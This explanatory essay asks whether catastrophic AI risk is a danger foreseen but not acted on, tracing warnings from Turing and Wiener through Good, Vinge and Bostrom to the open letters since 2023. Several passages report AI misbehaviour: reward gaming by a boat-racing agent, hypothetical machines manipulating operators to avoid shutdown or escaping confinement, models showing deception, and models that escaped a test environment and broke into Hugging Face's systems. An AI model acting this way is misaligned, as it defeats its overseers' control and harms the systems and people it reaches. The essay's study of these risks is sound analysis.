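# Is catastrophic AI risk a danger foreseen but not acted on?

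## What makes a danger foreseen and unheeded

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, damage on the scale of a national economy, or a lasting loss of human control. Human extinction is the extreme case. People have warned since the early 1950s that machines more capable than humans could escape human control, and since 2023 the heads of the companies building the most capable systems have said so too. People disagree about whether these warnings are like those about asbestos and leaded petrol, two dangers that governments and manufacturers knew about for decades but did little to reduce.

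On the neglect view, the warnings are sound and the people with the power to act are ignoring them. On the unproven-risk view, the comparison with past unheeded warnings fails because those came with evidence of harm that the warnings about AI lack. On the early-response view, governments and companies are already acting, and sooner than their predecessors acted on past dangers. Defining "catastrophic", "foreseen" or "unheeded" loosely enough would make any of the three views correct, so the definitions come first.

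### Where catastrophe begins

American legislators have set a fairly low threshold for catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A federal discussion draft from June used the same figures, Roll Call (2026) reported. So did a draft that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed to lawmakers, as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The June definition also largely matches recent state laws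 on advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Researchers who survey experts tend to mean something much bigger by "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a five-grade scale with a panel of 272 experts. On that scale, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These thresholds are 20,000 times higher than the House bill's in lives and 100 times higher in money. An incident with 51 casualties would be catastrophic under the bill but "substantial" on the survey's scale, two grades below the top.

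A low threshold for catastrophe makes sense in a statute. The figures in the House bill determine which risks a developer's safety plans must cover, and those plans should include accidents well short of the worst case. But a probability of catastrophe means little unless we know what kind of catastrophe it refers to. A law written for incidents with 51 casualties is only partial evidence that a government has responded to warnings about extinction, and an accident of that size would not prove those warnings right.

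### Tests for "foreseen" and "unheeded"

Max Bazerman, a Harvard scholar of decision-making, and Michael Watkins coined the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and that hijackers had tried to fly an Air France airliner into the Eiffel Tower in 1994. In 1995 it learned of a failed plot to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. A commission under Vice-President Al Gore had pointed to lax screening at airports. Sealing the cockpit doors of every airliner flying in the United States would have cost about $1 billion, by Bazerman's figure, and would have prevented the attacks.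 Nobody knew the date, the targets or the number of planes, but Bazerman argues that the government didn't need those details to anticipate the danger.

This account provides tests for other dangers. A danger is foreseen if someone has explained how the harm would come about, the people giving the warning know the subject well, and there is still time to act. That explanation matters because it gives people something specific to test or block, which a general foreboding about technology does not. The people giving the warning need not be a majority of their field.

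A foreseen danger is unheeded if those responsible could have taken a measure against it but did not, for some reason other than having weighed the measure and rejected it. Bazerman only implies this last condition when he puzzles over leaders who fail to act even when the expected benefits far outweigh the costs. A government that compares a precaution's cost with its likely benefit and declines it has made a decision, possibly a bad one, but has not neglected the danger.

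In practice, it is hard to tell whether people weighed a danger and decided not to act or simply ignored it. Bazerman describes opponents of climate policy moving from denying the problem, to denying responsibility for it, to saying that a remedy would cost too much. The last argument sounds like the result of weighing costs and benefits. One sign that someone really weighed them is a record showing that somebody had the job of making the comparison, gave reasons, and would have to revisit them if the evidence changed. Even then, the distinction is not sharp. When the Harvard Gazette asked Bazerman for *Missed opportunities* (2014) whether leaders fail to notice or notice and fail to act, he said the answer often lies somewhere in the middle.

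Hindsight is another difficulty. Bazerman drew up his list after the attacks, when it was obvious which items belonged on it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of intelligence warnings, points out that the signals of an upheaval are often weak or lost in noise. The tests therefore apply to what the warners said at the time, given the evidence they had.

Standards differ on how certain the danger must be. For Bazerman, the details of a predictable surprise may be unknown, but there is "little uncertainty that a large disaster awaits". The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies of hazards, sets a lower standard. It calls for action to reduce potential harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern, and warns against "paralysis by analysis". The unproven-risk view is strong by Bazerman's standard, since informed people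 do doubt that an AI disaster awaits, but weaker by the agency's. The tests above leave out probability, because a danger can be foreseen and still be unlikely. How much action an unlikely danger justifies is a separate calculation.

### Five steps of response

"Heeded" and "unheeded" are also too crude as a pair. Ikani argues that the success of a warning is a matter of degree, and she separates the quality of the analysis from the communication of the warning and from the willingness of decision-makers to receive it. For a danger that unfolds over years, the response can stand at any of five steps:

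1. People with the power to act notice the danger and acknowledge it.
2. Someone studies it, with enough money and access to learn how the harm could occur and what might prevent it.
3. Companies or governments answer with promises, which they can withdraw without a penalty.
4. Legislators or regulators answer with binding rules.
5. An authority enforces those rules, by inspecting and by penalising those who break them.

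A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it will apply at each level of dangerous capability. A framework that a developer adopts voluntarily belongs at the third step. The FRONTIER Act would move frameworks to the fourth by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Until Congress enacts it, the bill binds nobody and does not change where frameworks belong.

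Bazerman and Watkins use a shorter scale of recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Okoli (2021), in *Was the COVID-19 pandemic a predictable surprise?*, records the criticism that this scale treats these as separate failures in a fixed order. The five steps are open to the same criticism. A legislature may pass rules before anyone has studied the danger properly, and a government may slip back to an earlier step. In Bazerman's reading of the years before 2001, the Clinton administration recognised the threat to aviation but failed to prioritise it, and the Bush administration then failed even to recognise it. The steps also measure effort, which can be misdirected, as when inspectors strictly enforce a rule that does little about the danger.

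### When a measure is worth its cost

Under uncertainty, a measure is worth taking if

probability of the loss × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the measure.

Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and some measure would cut that chance by a tenth. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the measure is justified if it costs less than $20 billion. If the chance is only 0.1%, the measure is justified below $1 billion. A pessimist who believes the first figure and a sceptic who believes the second can still agree on any such measure that costs less than $1 billion, and they disagree only about those that cost between $1 billion and $20 billion.

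The calculation can also be run in reverse to find the probability at which a measure breaks even. A $5 billion programme with the same effect pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.5%. It is often easier to judge whether the chance exceeds that figure than to estimate it exactly.

Public debate tends to focus on how likely a catastrophe is and neglect what share of the risk a measure would remove, although both count equally in deciding how much to spend on it. A measure that removes 1% of the risk justifies a tenth as much spending as one that removes 10%. A measure that removes none justifies no spending, however likely the disaster, so a person can accept the warnings in full and still oppose a particular rule because they think it would not work.

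Similar reasoning appears in official standards and legislation. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, as Saeri and colleagues note. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This test compares the model's benefits with its dangers instead of pricing one precaution, but it also multiplies probability by magnitude.

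The rule ignores at least two things, whether a loss comes all at once and whether it can be reversed. It treats a loss of $10 trillion as equivalent to ten thousand separate losses of $1 billion, but a society can recover from the smaller losses one at a time and learn from each. It cannot recover from extinction, or correct the error that led to a permanent loss of control over its machines. Irreversibility is a reason to spend more than the rule allows, though the rule cannot be used to work out how much more.

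The second omission is harm done by the measure itself. The Cato Institute argues that a broad power to shut down AI models might stop an accident quickly but would also let an administration silence companies whose models produce content it dislikes. It therefore wants a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge. This harm should be counted as a cost. A measure with a direct cost of $5 billion and a one-in-ten chance of doing $200 billion of damage through abuse has an expected cost of $25 billion, so it fails the $20 billion limit that its direct cost alone would meet.

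### False alarms, missed alarms and timing

Anyone who follows the rule will act on many warnings that no disaster follows. If the chance of disaster is 2%, then 49 out of 50 such dangers will pass without one, and the precautions may still have been worth taking each time. A false alarm, in the strict sense, is a warning that people acted on although the danger was absent or slight, while a missed alarm is a correct warning that they did not act on in time. The European Environment Agency found that false alarms were rare compared with missed ones. But the two are hard to compare, because when a precaution works, the disaster does not occur, and the episode can afterwards look just like a false alarm.

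Waiting for better evidence would reduce false alarms, but it has a drawback that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his observation that a technology can still be controlled in its early stages, but people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become costly and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control becomes harder because groups gather around a technology, adjust their behaviour to it and gain a stake in its continued use.

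The unproven-risk view rests on the first half of the dilemma and the neglect view on the second. Collingridge recommended keeping options open, avoiding reliance on any one technology, and preferring decisions that people can reverse, rather than concluding that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling add that even when people lack knowledge of a new technology, similar decisions about other technologies may teach them what they need to avoid big mistakes. This is the best reason to consult the record of asbestos and leaded petrol, though the record's value depends on how similar those decisions are to the ones about AI.

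The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments may suddenly legislate on a problem they have known about for years when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. This policy window is usually short. It can be opened by a warning shot, which is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible, or by a catastrophe itself. The United States, for example, created its Office of Homeland Security only after the attacks of 2001. A year without legislation is therefore weak evidence that a government has refused to act. It is stronger evidence if a window opens and closes without anyone having a workable proposal ready.

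### How to tell which constraint binds

Preparedness means the tests, safeguards, legal powers, emergency plans and money in place before harm occurs. It may be inadequate because of uncertainty about the danger, developers' commercial incentives, or a lack of political will. The binding constraint is the obstacle that would most change what is done if it alone were removed.

Nobody can test by experiment which obstacle most limits action on AI risk, but each would produce a different pattern. If uncertainty is the main obstacle, new evidence should lead to new measures fairly quickly, and the measures still missing should mainly be those that only a high probability of catastrophe would justify. If commercial incentives are the main obstacle, companies should readily adopt precautions that cost them little and resist those that delay a product, but resist less when a rule also covers their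 rivals. If political will is the main obstacle, governments should fail to adopt workable proposals even where the evidence is accepted and the industry does not object, and the timing of laws should depend more on elections and scandals than on research. Comparisons help most where one obstacle differs and the others are similar, as between two countries with the same evidence and different governments.

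The test can mislead when obstacles work together. If a law needs both convincing evidence and a majority and has neither, supplying just one changes nothing, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither obstacle matters. In such cases, one has to ask what removing both would do. Bazerman warns against explaining such failures by a single cause, because the causes left untreated continue to do damage. He also gives a case in which two causes, public uncertainty and commercial interest, cannot be separated. Tobacco companies knew more about the hazards of smoking than public health experts did, and they spread confusion about those hazards to delay regulation. The resulting uncertainty was real, but more research alone would have reduced it only slowly while the companies still had a reason to spread doubt.

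## Warnings about intelligent machines from 1951 to 2022

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and he recommended destroying them all. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) begins its timeline of such warnings with Butler's. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that worked on the danger, chose ideas that still seemed significant to him. His list is therefore a poor guide to how often people who gave such warnings were wrong, though it is a good guide to what they said.

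Butler wrote in the age of steam. After the Second World War, people who had helped to invent the computer took up his worry.

### Turing, Wiener and the wrong purpose

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who set out the principles of the digital computer, raised the danger on a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he described ways in which machines might learn and improve. He thought that once they had started, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He proposed no safeguard. In another broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

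Turing's critics mostly disputed the premise that machines could think. In January 1952 the BBC recorded Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), in which Turing debated the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and others. Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Anyone who holds that view has no reason to ask how to control intelligent machines.

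Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a much fuller account of how things could go wrong. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, began with a program that played checkers (draughts). The program used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have complete control over them, because they no longer follow the steps that lead the machine to a move.

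Speed makes a machine harder to control, because its operator may learn too late that he should have switched it off. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

Wiener also warned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might make so many unsaleable bottles that he went bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that controls nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear war would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the expense of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who start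 a machine they cannot interrupt must make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener gave no date. He repeated some friends' guess that a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to endorse it. The guess proved right when Belle, a Bell Labs machine, earned a master's rating in 1983. Wiener asked nothing of governments, but he wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop as fast as the machines' performance, and scientists to use their imagination to examine where new powers might lead.

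Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied four months later in the same journal. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

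Samuel was right that Wiener's talk of slaves outwitting their masters suggested a will that no machine possessed. But the bottle factory can go wrong without a will if its instructions leave something out. The trouble would arise in Samuel's subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can specify a rule without foreseeing everything that follows from it. Wiener had also already answered the "nothing comes out" argument by pointing to the program that beat Samuel.

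Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. By then computers had done a great deal of good and no disaster had occurred. But Wiener had set no date, so twenty years without a disaster were weak evidence against him. Samuel also admitted in a draft that the latest advances in chips would have made Wiener more worried.

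Around 1950, TIME's *Come the Revolution* reported that hard-headed businessmen were listening to Wiener as a prophet, and that many agreed his revolution in automation had begun. His warnings were less welcome than his forecasts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts how the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the machine age in 1949 and rejected two drafts. In the second, he wrote that machines would do what people asked of them, not what people ought to ask. By the 1960s, journalists often treated the subject as folklore. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature by Burck (1964), opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines.

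### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, described a different mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
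3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers often leave out the condition at the end of Good's statement. The condition is awkward because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to make it docile.

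The weak point is between the third step and the fourth. A machine may be able to improve on itself and yet find each further improvement harder than the last. Suppose that an improvement of one unit enables the machine to find a further improvement of *r* units, and that the same ratio holds in every round. The total gain is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is 0.5, the gains add up to two units and the process dies out. If *r* is 1.1, each round adds more than the last and the total grows without limit. Good's argument shows that *r* is above zero, but an explosion requires it to be at least 1. John von Neumann, another founder of computing, had seen the importance of such a threshold in the late 1940s. In lectures that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that machines below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above that level the process could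 become "explosive".

Good chose to answer an objection about cost. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could already produce brains by having children. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He offered no calculation for this, and Bowden's objection does not apply to the fourth step in any case.

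Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he wanted one. He opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building it early. Barrat connects this hope with the Cold War and with the role of computing machines in defeating Germany. Yet in 1959 Good had written that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

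In 1970, I. J. Good wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so large that people should start an association to consider them. He hoped they would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why cutting off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed.

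By 1998 Good had reversed his view. In a biographical note for an award ceremony, he wrote that he suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death.

### Vinge sets a deadline and Joy calls for a halt

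In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, told a symposium held partly by NASA that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Longterm Wiki's *Early Warnings (1950s-2000)* quotes the prediction. Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and added an argument against confining the machine. He suggested that a person confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, think of some helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

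Vinge had little hope of preventing such machines. He argued that a law against them would only ensure that someone else got them first, and he preferred to look for safer routes, such as technology that amplifies human intelligence. Critics often treated the idea of a singularity as a religious faith. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report from a London think tank, records the taunt "rapture of the nerds" and a more careful objection from the physicist Eric Chaisson. He accepted that superintelligence might emerge, but saw no reason to think it would be a sharper break than earlier steps in the growth of complexity.

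Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, so his warning was harder to dismiss as a novelist's. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited damage. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. He called for people to relinquish certain lines of research, with inspections modelled on those for biological weapons and an oath for scientists. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had extrapolated the technology but left out society, which usually adapts to new inventions and restrains them.

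### From a sceptical panel to the Asilomar principles

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, formally took up the question by convening a panel under its president, Eric Horvitz. The panel was close to the body that Good had asked for 38 years earlier. It met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Most panellists were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control, though they recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The panellists knew the field and had considered the question carefully, and by the test in the previous section their judgement was not neglect. They reached it before researchers had discovered most of what neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, could do.

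Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the older arguments together. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that an extremely capable machine could pursue almost any goal, even a trivial one. Whatever its goal, the machine would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, and it might behave well only until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. He cited surveys of experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040, but he set no date himself. He mainly asked researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone built such a machine.

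The response was louder than the response to Wiener or Good, and often scornful. Eden notes that an American think tank called the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing similar concerns. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Eden complains that critics tended to attack the plots of films. People who gave serious warnings had rejected the idea of a robot uprising and expected harm from machines indifferent to people, as Wiener's bottle factory is indifferent to its owner. Eden's think tank had an interest in having the debate taken seriously, but the texts support him on this point.

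Ng's remark reflects a reasonable argument that effort spent on a remote problem may be wasted, because nobody yet knows what the machines will look like. Researchers who signed an open letter in January 2015 responded to this argument by asking only for research to make AI systems robust and ensure that they do what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, organised the letter, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. In the five steps of response, this moved the danger from noticed to studied, on a small budget.

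In January 2017 the same institute gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 non-binding principles. These included planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, strictly controlling systems designed to improve or copy themselves, and not cutting corners on safety to win a race. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, describes a programme that ranged from retraining coal miners as web developers to inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a machine works out what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to solve the problem Wiener had raised 57 years earlier.

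### How the predictions have fared

Wiener's mechanism is the best supported by later evidence. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the course. The boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and catching fire, and still scored about 20% more than human players. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had collected about 60 such cases by 2020. Most were harmless, and engineers could watch the boat and correct the reward. The danger Wiener described requires a machine too fast or too important to interrupt. No toy example demonstrates that, though the agents that broke into outside companies' computers during tests in 2026 came closer.

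Two remarks on how the machines would work also hold up well. Wiener foresaw that designers would lose sight of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, which is a fair description of modern neural networks. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which counts against Longterm Wiki's criticism that the early warners did not expect such networks.

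The self-sustaining explosion is still in dispute. AI systems now do some AI research, so the loop that Good described exists in some form, and *r* is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an explosion, which would put *r* below 1. The finding concerns present systems and does not settle how *r* will change. Good's and Vinge's arguments that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of confinement also remain untested, because no such machine exists.

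None of the predicted dates has proved right so far. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023 without coming true. Turing's range of a thousand years is too long to be useful, and Joy's and Bostrom's dates have not yet come. On jobs, Wiener predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" caused by factories with almost no workers, but Samuel wrote in 1981 that nobody had yet fully realised the automatic factory.

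Some forecasts also underestimated computers. In 1952 Wiener took comfort in the belief that computers would always be far less complex than brains, and he thought they would be largely unable to store and process information, which turned out to be what they do best. Freethink writes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is fair to his forecast of mass unemployment, but not to his account of machines given the wrong purposes. A wrong date is a reason to distrust the next date from the same source, but it is weak evidence about whether the mechanism is sound.

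One part of the danger met the previous section's tests for foresight by 1960, because an expert had explained how machines could do harm by following their instructions and there was ample time to act. The claim that machines might permanently take control rested on a longer argument, and nobody could check its main step until machines began to do research.

### What the warners asked for

Few of these warnings included anything for a government to do. Turing and Vinge proposed no public measure, Wiener appealed to the imagination of scientists, and Good wanted an association. Bostrom and the 2015 signatories mostly wanted research, which governments could at least have funded. Joy's proposed inspections were the clearest measure that only states could carry out, but they covered such wide areas of science, and the danger was so loosely specified, that a government could reasonably have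 considered and rejected them. Musk made a more ordinary political request in July 2017, when he urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster rather than after one, but he did not say what the rules should be.

For most of this period, nobody had proposed a measure for governments to adopt or refuse, which weakens the charge that they ignored the danger before 2023. The charge fits the AI profession better, since the association Good proposed would have cost almost nothing. Longterm Wiki says that nearly nobody worked on the safety of intelligent machines during the decades of slow progress after 1970, and dates organised research to the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000. It attributes the neglect to the weakness of the machines, the subject's link to science fiction, and the fact that people were rewarded for building AI but not for worrying about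 it.

### Whether the warnings sped up the technology

The Singularity Institute began as an attempt to hasten AI, but its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the dangers soon afterwards. Shane Legg already regarded human-level AI as a grave danger when he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The company aimed to build human-level AI, and few investors at the time would consider such a venture. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ego, Fear and Money*, a *New York Times* investigation, that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, a backer of the institute, at a party for its annual conference. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

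Fear of the technology, and of who would own it, also played a part in the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (Google had bought DeepMind the year before.) The two men and several researchers announced OpenAI that December, with pledges of $1 billion. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the field, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

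That is good evidence about motives, even if Altman was partly teasing when he complimented a man who wanted OpenAI to stop. It is weaker evidence that AI arrived much sooner as a result. A neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Google hired its inventors the next year for ordinary commercial reasons. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, other companies would probably have pursued the same methods, though perhaps later and with less money.

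The warnings also included reasons to build intelligent machines. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building one. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued that a culture must rush towards them anyway to grow strong enough to survive plagues and asteroids. Vinge, and Good in later life, believed that nobody could prevent a dangerous machine. A worried person with money who shares that belief may decide that the best option left is to build it first and more carefully. In March 2015 Altman proposed an alternative, calling on all governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. None had done so when he helped to found OpenAI nine months later.

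## The case that the warnings since 2023 have gone unheeded

Before 2023, hardly anyone who warned about intelligent machines had asked governments for a specific measure. Since then, researchers and company leaders have asked for a six-month pause, a ban, and the means to slow the whole industry down. By early December 2026, they had been given none of these. On the neglect view, this is because those in power are ignoring the warnings.

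### What the neglect view claims

People who hold this view think the danger is growing faster than the precautions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from February 2026, he said that some concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year, when frontier models began to show early signs of deception and cheating. Companies had expanded their safety commitments over the same period. But he said that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Even if binding rules replace promises, people can end up less safe than before if the systems improve faster than the rules do.

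Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He told CBS News in 2025 that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, compared the world's attitude to sending an out-of-office reply to a superior alien civilisation that has emailed to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, counts competition between companies and between states among the main sources of catastrophic risk. He rejects the objection that worrying about extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation, arguing that societies can manage several risks at once.

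Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calling for an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that training shapes a model's behaviour without letting engineers choose its goals, so a superintelligence would probably have goals its makers did not intend. In their view, it would have no reason to spare people who were in its way, and its makers would not survive to correct the mistake.

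These people disagree about what response would be adequate. Bengio hopes for rules and agreements that keep pace with the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think anything short of a halt fails to heed the warning, no matter how much testing and inspection it includes. A charge of neglect is hard to assess without knowing what would have satisfied the person making it, and the public warnings are the best record of what these people wanted.

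### The two warnings of 2023

The first request came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. The signatories also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

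Fortune (2023) reported that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had more than 1,100 signatures after a week. By August 2026 it had 31,810. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the signatories. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the request was narrow and left alone most AI research and every system already on the market.

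It was therefore easy to tell that nobody had complied. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Musk announced his own new AI company in July.

The second warning was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence so that more people could agree. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with more than 100 professors of AI. The chief executives of the three leading developers, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, which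 led some critics to call the statement publicity.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. The White House press secretary said the risks of AI had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities. Summits and new public institutes for AI safety followed within months, although it is hard to tell how much the one-sentence statement contributed to them. The signatories had not named any measure to take or anyone responsible for taking it.

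### From a prohibition to a request for brakes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much larger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The institute later counted 134,015 signatories, who ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. The statement did not specify who should impose the ban, or how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

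The next warning came from inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI research.

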